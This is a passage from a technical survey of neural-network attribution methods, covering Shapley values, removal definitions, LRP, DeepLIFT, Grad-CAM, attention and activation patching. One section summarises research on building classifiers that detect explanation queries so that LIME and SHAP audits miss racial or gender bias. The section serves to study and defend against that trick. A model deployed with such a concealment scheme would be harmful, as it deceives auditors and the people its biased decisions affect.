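Integrated Gradients gave (2/3, 4/3) for the same input and baseline. The results differ because Integrated Gradients increases the features together along a straight line, whereas this method switches each one on completely before the next. This method matches the evenly weighted linear fit here because there are only two features. With three or more, the two generally differ.

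The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency, another name for completeness, requires the credits to add up to v(all features) − v(no features). Dummy requires zero credit for a feature that never changes v. Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that have the same effect on v in every combination. Linearity requires a feature's credit in a sum of games to equal the sum of its credits in the individual games. Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different set, which includes a consistency axiom requiring that a feature's credit not fall if its contribution grows or stays the same in every combination. Linearity has the same practical benefit for encoding models as it did for Integrated Gradients.

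Shapley values can hide how features interact, although their uniqueness is a strong argument for using them. For both functions that occlusion handled poorly, max(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂, the Shapley values at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero are (1/2, 1/2), even though either feature is enough for the max and both are necessary for the product. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses Shapley residuals, an additional measure that can reveal such interactions.

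### Why exact values take 2^d evaluations

Each of the d features is either present or absent, so the formula uses v(S) for all 2^d sets S. Ten features need 1,024 evaluations and twenty need about a million. The calculation is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels unless the user first groups the pixels into regions.

One shortcut is to sample random orders. For each order, the procedure starts from the baseline, switches on the features one by one, and records each change in the output. With d features, this takes d + 1 evaluations per order and produces one estimate for every feature. The estimates from each order add up to the correct total, so their averages across orders do too, but the average for an individual feature may still be far off.

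KernelSHAP uses a linear fit like LIME's, but Lundberg and Lee derive the weights that make its coefficients equal the Shapley values:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where k is the number of features present and C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when k = 0 or k = d, which forces the fit to match the output exactly at the baseline and at the full input. In the two-input example, this means that φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 2, and the best compromise for the remaining two masked inputs is again (1/2, 3/2).

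With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a set of one or nine features a weight of 0.1 and a set of five a weight of about 0.0014. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) points out that most sets therefore contribute little, so KernelSHAP can concentrate on the others. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found this kind of regression much more accurate than sampling feature orders, though sampling was effective for small or nearly linear models.

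### What does "removed" mean?

So far, a removed feature has taken its baseline value. Two other definitions of removal are common, and they can lead to different credits for the same model and input. Here, x_S denotes the features that are present, and X_rest denotes random values of the others.

- Fixed value: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). The baseline fills the gaps.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Values from randomly chosen examples in the data fill the gaps, whatever x_S is.
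- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Only values that occur together with x_S fill the gaps.

Researchers also call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. The two agree if the features are independent, which is rare. Suppose a table contains age and years of work experience. To remove experience for a 20-year-old, the marginal version may insert 35 years, while the conditional version would insert two or three.

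Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the consequences with a small model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The output at (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
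|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is present. The conditional average then rises to 1 because x₂ determines x₁, even though the model never uses x₂. The marginal Shapley values are (1/2, 0) and the conditional ones are (1/4, 1/4). Even if x₂ equals x₁ only 90% of the time, the conditional values are (0.3, 0.2), so x₂ still gets two fifths of the credit.

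This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and the conditional v does depend on x₂. The uniqueness theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't determine which version of v to use.

### The dispute over marginal and conditional removal

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but then assume independent features to make the calculation feasible, which gives marginal averages instead. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat this as an approximation error and extend KernelSHAP to correct it. They warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages are correct and the correction is a mistake.

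Their argument is that a model's inputs cause its output, and changing one input doesn't change the others. An average that lets x₁ change whenever x₂ does therefore mixes the effect of x₂ with that of x₁. How the features influence each other in the world is irrelevant, because the aim is to explain the model's output.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also warn that if a regulator bans a feature and the developer complies, conditional Shapley values may still give that feature substantial credit, making the model appear to violate the ban. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven.

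They also show that conditional averages are fragile when the data are sparse. If each of a person's feature values is unique in the dataset, any one of them identifies that person. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same amount. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data causes this. Smoothing helps, but then the credits depend on how much smoothing the user chose.

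The argument for conditional removal is that marginal removal creates unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on 10,000 generated cases with 20 features each. In 99% of cases all the features agreed, apart from noise, and in the remaining 1% the first five took the opposite value to the rest. An outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to those five features. With marginal removal, the five features given the most credit were not the correct set in a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal produced far fewer errors. Marginal removal made these errors because it combines parts of different cases, which breaks the agreement between features and creates new outliers.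 Its credits describe how the detector responds to those artificial cases, which people rarely want to know.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on the sex column. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal credit for sex was zero, while the conditional credits were similar for both networks. By Janzing and colleagues' reasoning, zero is correct because the new network no longer responds to that column. But an auditor would want to know that the network still treats men and women much as before, probably by inferring sex from other columns.

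So the disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. Only the marginal version distinguishes between two models that agree on all realistic inputs but differ elsewhere. Covert and colleagues also argue for conditional removal because it is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability, given an assumed distribution for the data. That is true when v is treated as a prediction from partial information, but it doesn't follow that the user should be dividing up such a prediction.

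Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose of the explanation. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. This test somewhat favours marginal removal, since setting a feature of a linear model to its mean changes the output by exactly its marginal attribution. Still, a rejected applicant who asks about the bank's model would gain little from an explanation that credits features the model ignores.

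For their second case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, because it shared credit with genes that the model had dropped. Fitting the model with a different penalty, which spread the weights across correlated genes, also improved the marginal ranking. A researcher who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the definition of removal.

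This seems the most sensible resolution, and it suggests using marginal or fixed-value removal to find out what a given model computes. For example, neighbouring pixels in natural photographs are strongly correlated, so conditional removal in an encoding model could credit pixels outside the region that affects the model neuron, which would make the map of its receptive field too large.

Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal removal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both are seriously flawed, because conditional removal needs a further model of how the features depend on each other and marginal removal needs the original model to handle inputs unlike its training data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing, and *Statistical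 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

### Hiding a biased classifier

A dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate when run on real people's data but appear harmless when explained with either method.

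They started with a classifier that used only race or only gender. They then altered copies of the real data the way LIME or SHAP would, and trained a second classifier to tell the copies from the originals. The combined system first checks whether an input looks real. If it does, the system uses the biased classifier. Otherwise it uses a harmless rule based on one or two decoy features unrelated to race or gender. LIME and SHAP query the system mostly with altered inputs, so their explanations mostly describe the harmless rule.

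Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows the share of held-out cases in which the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
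| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

With two decoys, SHAP was harder to fool because its credits must add up to the difference from the average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features. The attack on SHAP also changed some of the classifier's decisions. The disguised system agreed with the original biased classifier on 91% of held-out cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime, where the attack had its perfect score. In the attack on LIME, agreement was 100% on all three datasets.

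The attack requires a developer who intends to deceive, and it is not evidence that ordinary models behave this way. But an ordinary model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is largely accidental, because training never corrected it.

Conditional removal is one possible defence because it keeps inputs realistic, but the conditional averages are hard to estimate. Frye and colleagues propose either a generative model that fills in the missing features or a second network that learns to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) argues that training the second network is even harder than training the original.

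Another proposal, by Yeh and colleagues in 2022, is to multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that improbable inputs have little influence. The credits then apply to this product rather than to the model itself. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent, normally distributed features and f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f exactly, so x₁ gets no credit even though it is the only feature that affects f.

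Their own method, ManifoldShap, uses marginal removal but discards masked inputs that fall outside a region Z of realistic data:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z],

where "do" means setting the features by hand. The user has to train a classifier to recognise Z, so the protection can only be as good as that classifier. ManifoldShap also doesn't fully escape the earlier dilemma. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so setting x₂ to 1 leaves only cases where x₁ is 1, and x₂ gets 1/4 again. With weaker correlations, Taufiq and colleagues find that it depends much less on the data distribution than conditional removal does. Work on defences has continued, for example with *SHLIME* (2025), which is aimed at the same attack.

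### Cost and practice for language models

With language models, the user normally removes parts of the prompt and measures how the log-probability of the model's original answer changes. If the model wrote a new answer each time, there would be no single number to divide among the parts of the prompt.

The number of runs rises quickly with prompt length. For 1,000 tokens, occlusion takes 1,001 runs, and Shapley values from 100 random orders take about 100,000. Gradient-based methods usually need far fewer. With an autoregressive model, reusing the computation for tokens before the first removed one can save some work, but this helps little if the masks remove tokens throughout the text.

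Using larger features reduces the number of runs more effectively. If the prompt consists of ten retrieved documents, computing exact Shapley values for the documents takes 1,024 runs, and occlusion takes 11. Using sentences as features is a reasonable compromise for many prompts, although it doesn't show which word in a sentence mattered. Removal also works when a company offers a model only through an interface that doesn't provide gradients, as long as the interface returns probabilities for a given answer.

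Text is often redundant. If a prompt mentions a person's name twice, erasing either mention alone may not change the output, in which case occlusion assigns almost no importance to either. Shapley values and random masks handle this better because they include cases where both mentions are removed.

There is also no neutral way to remove a word. Deleting it shifts the positions of the words after it and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it with zeros or padding has the same problems as using them as baselines. The choice of method can affect the conclusions, as it did in the ablation tests by Liu and colleagues. Using another language model to fill the gap keeps the text natural, but this is conditional removal. If "Tower" is removed from "the Eiffel Tower", for example, the other model will probably restore it.

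## Passing the output backwards by special rules

Several attribution methods use a backward pass like the one that computes a gradient, but replace the chain rule at some layers. They need about as little computation as a gradient, and some of them solve the saturation problem. But with some of the new rules, the map is almost the same whichever class score the user is explaining.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

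In the backward pass, a ReLU with input y receives a signal R from the layer above. The plain gradient passes R on only if y is positive. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, passes R on only if R is positive, regardless of y. Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

| y | R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
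| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A later variant, RectGrad, passes R on only if R times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. All three alternatives produce much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient, but Wang and colleagues point out that deconvolution and guided backpropagation can't identify features that lower the output.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation can also miss features that raise the output. In the two-input example, 2 − ReLU(2 − x₁ − 2x₂), the signal passed back to the ReLU is always −1. Both methods discard this negative signal, so their credits are (0, 0) everywhere, even at (0.5, 0.5), where the unit is below its ceiling and the gradient is (1, 2). If the network instead computes the same function as s − ReLU(s − 2), with s = x₁ + 2x₂, they discard only the signal through the ReLU and keep the direct one through s. The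 credits are then (1, 2) everywhere, even at (1, 1), where the gradient is zero. Both methods therefore violate implementation invariance.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It passes back portions of the output itself, called relevance. The principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total:

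Σᵢ Rᵢ (inputs) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (any later layer) = … = f(x).

Suppose that unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ before its ReLU. The epsilon rule divides the unit's relevance in proportion to what each input added to zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ,

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the constants bⱼ absorb some of the relevance, so the credits of the inputs add up exactly to the output only if all the constants are zero.

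In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient × input, apart from the effect of ε. To see why, suppose each unit's relevance is its activation times the derivative gⱼ of the output, so that Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ for an active unit. The zⱼ in the denominator cancels, which leaves Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. This is again an activation times a derivative, so the pattern continues down to the input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports this equivalence for all networks with piecewise linear activations.

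The epsilon rule therefore fails at saturation too. At (1, 1) in the two-input example, the ReLU in 2 − ReLU(2 − x₁ − 2x₂) has an input of −1 and outputs 0. The whole output comes from the constant 2, which absorbs all the relevance, so neither input gets any credit. Some versions of the rule, such as the one in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), leave the constants out of the denominator. The credits are still (0, 0) for this network, but they become (2/3, 4/3) if the network computes s − ReLU(s − 2), where s = x₁ + 2x₂.

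For images, many users prefer the z⁺ rule, which divides relevance among the positive contributions only:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺] · Rⱼ,

where (a)⁺ means ReLU(a). Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, uses the same rule for layers that follow a ReLU. The maps are less noisy than those of the epsilon rule.

### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) deals with saturation by passing back finite differences. Its method, DeepLIFT, runs the network once on the baseline (called the reference) and once on the input, and records how much each unit's activation changes. Each step in the network then gets a multiplier, which plays the role of a derivative. For a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the rescale rule uses the change in output divided by the change in input.

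| In the two-input example | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Output of the ReLU | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| f | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The ReLU's multiplier is (−2)/(−3) = 2/3. Multiplying along the path from each feature to the output gives (−1) · (2/3) · (−1) = 2/3 for x₁ and (−2) · (2/3) · (−1) = 4/3 for x₂. Each feature changed by 1, so its credit equals this product, and the two credits add up to 2.

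Integrated Gradients gave the same result because 2/3 is the ReLU's average slope between the baseline and the input. In deeper networks the two methods can differ, since DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope separately and then multiplies the averages, while Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point and then averages the products. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but it does not satisfy implementation invariance in general.

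Using differences also helps with thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but gradient × input gives x a credit of 10.1 and the constant a credit of −10. At x = 9.9 both credits are 0. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives x a credit of 0.1 at x = 10.1 and 0 at x = 9.9. This matters for a model of a neuron that doesn't fire until its input reaches a threshold.

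The rescale rule can mislead when features interact. For min(x₁, x₂) at (3, 2) with a baseline of zero, it gives all the credit to x₂, the smaller input, although raising either input alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore propose RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to the Shapley values. Here it gives each input a credit of 1.

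The choice of reference matters as much as it does for Integrated Gradients. For networks that read DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using the expected frequencies of the four bases as the reference, and also by averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It uses a late convolutional layer, normally the last, whose output consists of feature maps A₁, …, A_K. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records where in the image the network detected one learned pattern. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over the positions p in each grid,

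ωₖ = averageₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p),

and uses these averages to combine the feature maps:

M(p) = ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ(p)).

The user then enlarges M to the size of the image. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last grid is 7 × 7, so each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square of a 224 × 224 photograph. The map can show which object in a scene raised the score, but not which edge or texture. The final ReLU also hides the places that lowered the score. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the map by the one from guided backpropagation, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it inherits that method's limitations.

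Grad-CAM's averaging over positions is a problem for encoding models of visual cortex. If a voxel responds to a pattern only in the left half of the visual field, its readout weights are large on the left and near zero on the right. Grad-CAM averages these weights, so its map will highlight the pattern on both sides.

### Reconstructing the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that in a simple random network, guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image, whatever class the user selects. The method produces sharp outlines of the object in a photograph, which make it look like a better explanation than it is.

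Their network has one convolutional layer with many random filters, a ReLU, and random output weights. For each small patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to the patch and have a positive output weight. A filter responds only if it has a positive dot product with the patch, so the responding filters share a component in the direction of the patch. Their other components are random and average out. The sum therefore resembles the patch, and the patches together resemble the image. Choosing another class selects a different random half of the responding filters, but the average is the same. The plain gradient also includes filters with negative output weights, which cancel the positive ones and leave noise.

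Small filters matter because they have few random components to average out. With filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, on the order of a thousand are enough to reconstruct the image closely. A network in which every hidden unit took the whole image as input gave a worse reconstruction with 70,000 units than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Deconvolution produced noise until Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood. Max-pooling mostly selects filters that responded, so deconvolution then behaves much like guided backpropagation.

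The theorem applies to random weights. In the trained classifier VGG-16, the early filters block patches without edges, so the map shows outlines instead of the full photograph, but it still hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 images, and the maps differed much less with guided backpropagation or deconvolution than with the plain gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby". This changed the gradient map substantially but barely changed the other two.

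### Losing the class on the way back

The z⁺ rule has a similar defect for a different reason. Suppose every layer has two units and passes relevance back in the same way. The first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second unit sends 40% and 60%. All the relevance for class A starts in the first unit, and all the relevance for class B starts in the second. One layer down, the relevance is (0.7, 0.3) for A and (0.4, 0.6) for B. After two layers it is (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and after five, each unit's relevance differs between the classes by about 0.002.

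In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove a general version. The z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries at each layer. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, cγᵀ. Applying this matrix to a starting vector v gives c · (γᵀv), so the class affects only the scale of the map, and normalising the map for display removes that effect. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones because each unit passes relevance only to nearby units.

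On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. Many of the converging methods also fail randomization tests, because randomizing the weights in the last layers barely changes their maps.

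Negative relevance prevents the convergence. The epsilon rule avoids it because it is close to gradient × input. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM avoid it because they use the true gradient, and occlusion, LIME and SHAP because they have no backward pass. DeepLIFT avoids it because its linear rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged.

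Supporters of LRP have responded by using the epsilon rule in the final dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this combination made the VGG-16 maps sensitive to the last layers, but mainly by brightening or dimming whole areas, and that convergence still occurred in ResNet-50. Supporters have also proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result more sensitive to the class, but it relies on the small difference that remains between the maps after convergence.

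Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) report in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that Binder and colleagues object to the randomization tests themselves. Binder and colleagues argue that units with large activations tend to keep making large contributions when the later layers are random. They also find that randomization tests rank methods differently from tests that remove high-scoring pixels. Zheng and colleagues offer their own explanation, that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule all align the map with the input by filtering out negative terms. They conclude that the maps show what input information the network used, instead of scoring each input.

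This is a reasonable defence of the maps as pictures, but anyone who makes it accepts that the maps do not divide credit for one particular output. Good results in pixel-removal tests don't show that they do, either. Sixt and colleagues note that the standard image datasets mostly contain one object per picture, and removing that object will damage the prediction even if the map would have been the same for every class. The defect is worse for encoding models, because voxels differ only in their readout weights and a converging rule therefore gives all of them nearly the same map.

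### Attention weights and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, seem to come with an attribution built in. For each token j, an attention layer computes weights Aⱼᵢ that add up to 1 over the tokens i, and outputs the weighted sum

oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is a value vector computed from token i. It is tempting to interpret Aⱼᵢ as the importance of token i.

Attention weights record only one step in the computation, so they are a doubtful attribution for its output. They omit the values they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the sum, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. The weights also leave out the feed-forward layers and the residual connections, which carry information around the attention layers. They are never negative, and they are the same whichever next word the user wants to explain.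 Attention rollout multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers to trace attention back to the input, but it has the same omissions. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights count as explanations, and some follow-up work identifies conditions under which they are informative.

LRP can include the values, but it needs a rule for the product Aⱼᵢvᵢ, because both factors depend on the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers early on, to score attention heads instead of words. In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the values. This version, which You and colleagues call CP-LRP, gives a word no credit for directing attention to another word.

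Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP in 2024 to fix this. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax, which turns raw scores into weights, by a rule equivalent to gradient × input. This step does not fully conserve relevance, because part of the softmax's output behaves like a constant. The softmax outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero.

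You and colleagues show that splitting products in half violates implementation invariance. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24, a network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ gets credits of (6, 6, 12), while one that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gets (12, 6, 6). They then built two small attention networks without a softmax that compute the same function in different orders. The AttnLRP credits for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while Integrated Gradients gave identical credits.

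They also compared the methods on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify texts from two datasets, SST and IMDB. In the table, r is the average correlation with occlusion credits. Δ compares the model's output when they remove tokens from least to most relevant with its output when they remove them in the reverse order. A higher Δ is better.

| Method | SST, r | SST, Δ | IMDB, r | IMDB, Δ |
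|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Both versions of LRP did far better than rollout. You et al. favour CP-LRP and attribute AttnLRP's errors to its softmax rule, especially in the middle and later layers. But the only large difference between the two is the correlation on SST, and occlusion is a questionable standard for redundant text. When Achtibat et al. compared AttnLRP with Ali et al.'s version, AttnLRP performed better. The evidence supports using some form of LRP rather than attention weights, but it doesn't yet show which form is better.

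Recent work has made LRP easier to run. Arras and colleagues show that a modified gradient × input can compute both versions in one backward pass, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for forecasting models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) extends the calculation to trace how relevance flows between layers, to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the elementary operations that the software records, so LRP no longer needs separate code for each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions for transformers do not attribute relevance to the positions of tokens.

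LRP has many possible rules, which makes comparisons with other methods harder to interpret. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studies transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. It compares LRP with Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, rollout and random credits, and uses the same evaluation to select the best combination of LRP rules for each architecture. Selecting rules by performance is sensible, but it favours LRP in the comparison unless the researchers select them on separate data or tune the other methods as carefully.

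## Credit for internal units, in artificial and biological networks

Researchers divide a network's output among its internal units, such as the filters of an image classifier or the attention heads of a language model, to learn which parts of the network contributed to it. Attribution to pixels or words doesn't show this. Most of the methods are versions of the ones for inputs, but choosing a baseline is easier because a unit's activation on a second input can serve as one, without any need to decide how to represent an absent word.

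Neuroscientists have asked the same question about brains for much longer by studying what animals and patients can no longer do after damage to one area.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend Integrated Gradients to hidden units. Their measure, conductance, counts only the part of the features' total credit that passes through one unit y:

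Cond_y(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

where both derivatives refer to the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the line from the baseline to the input.

Conductance is complete for each layer. If y₁, …, yₘ are the units of one layer, the chain rule gives

Σⱼ (∂f/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The conductances of the layer therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′), as the Integrated Gradients credits do. This assumes that every path from the input to the output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual connections would have to count as part of the layer.

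The original implementation was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, show that conductance is the same as a path integral computed directly on the hidden layer. The sum Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ is just dy/dα, the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the line, so

Cond_y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα.

A program only has to record the unit's activation and gradient at each step.

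One network can compute the two-input example, min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2), as s − ReLU(s − 2), where s = x₁ + 2x₂. Between the baseline and the input (1, 1), the unit s rises from 0 to 3 and the unit ReLU(s − 2) rises from 0 to 1. Their output weights are 1 and −1, so their conductances are 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Another network can compute the same function as 2 − ReLU(2 − s). Its only ReLU falls from 2 to 0 and has a conductance of 2. The units get different credits because the two networks are wired differently.

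Conductance also handles saturation. If a unit that computes s feeds into a later unit with a ceiling of 2, then at s = 3 the gradient and the gradient times the activation are both zero, but the unit's conductance is 2.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs, using an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each photograph, they disabled each of the ten filters with the highest conductance in turn and recorded how much the predicted label's score fell. These falls had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient × activation. They argue that the test favours gradient × activation because disabling one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That is plausible, but the test still doesn't support conductance.

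Two other tests are more favourable. Disabling 3.7 of the high-conductance filters was enough, on average, to change the predicted label. Dhamdhere and colleagues also chose filters by their average importance for a class and trained small classifiers on them. With five filters, the classifiers were right 69% of the time if conductance made the choice and 57% if gradient × activation did. With twenty filters the difference shrank to 88% against 84%. (A later section covers the use of conductance to predict fMRI responses.)

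### Activation patching

Activation patching swaps a unit's activation between two runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads a language model uses to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". She needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", and an output to explain, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". She then

1. runs the second prompt and stores the activation a′ of every head,
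2. runs the first prompt and notes the output,
3. runs the first prompt again, but overwrites one head's activation a with a′ and lets the later layers respond.

The change in the output is the head's effect:

Δ = F(a′) − F(a),

where F gives the output as a function of that one activation. A large fall suggests that the head carries information about which monument the prompt mentions. A head that only helps with grammar should have nearly the same activation in both runs, so swapping it changes little. This is an advantage over setting the activation to zero, which would remove everything the head does and might produce a state that never occurs in normal use.

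Patching one unit at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two heads can supply the answer, swapping only one has no effect. Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, inserting an activation from the first prompt into a run on the second. Either head's activation would then restore the answer, so both heads would get full credit. In both directions, the credits need not add up to the difference between the runs.

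The other problem is the amount of computation, because every swap needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one gradient. Write δ = a′ − a for the change in a unit's activation. The Taylor expansion of F around a is

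F(a + δ) = F(a) + δ·∇F(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …,

where H contains the second derivatives. Dropping everything after the linear term leaves

Δ ≈ δ·∇F(a).

Two forward passes give a and a′ for every unit, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The estimate is again gradient × input, with a′ as the baseline. Its sign is reversed because the patch replaces a with a′.

The estimate therefore has the same saturation problem. If the output is min(s, 2) and the patch changes s from 3 to 0, the true effect is −2 but the estimate is 0. If the patch changes s from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2 but the estimate is 3.

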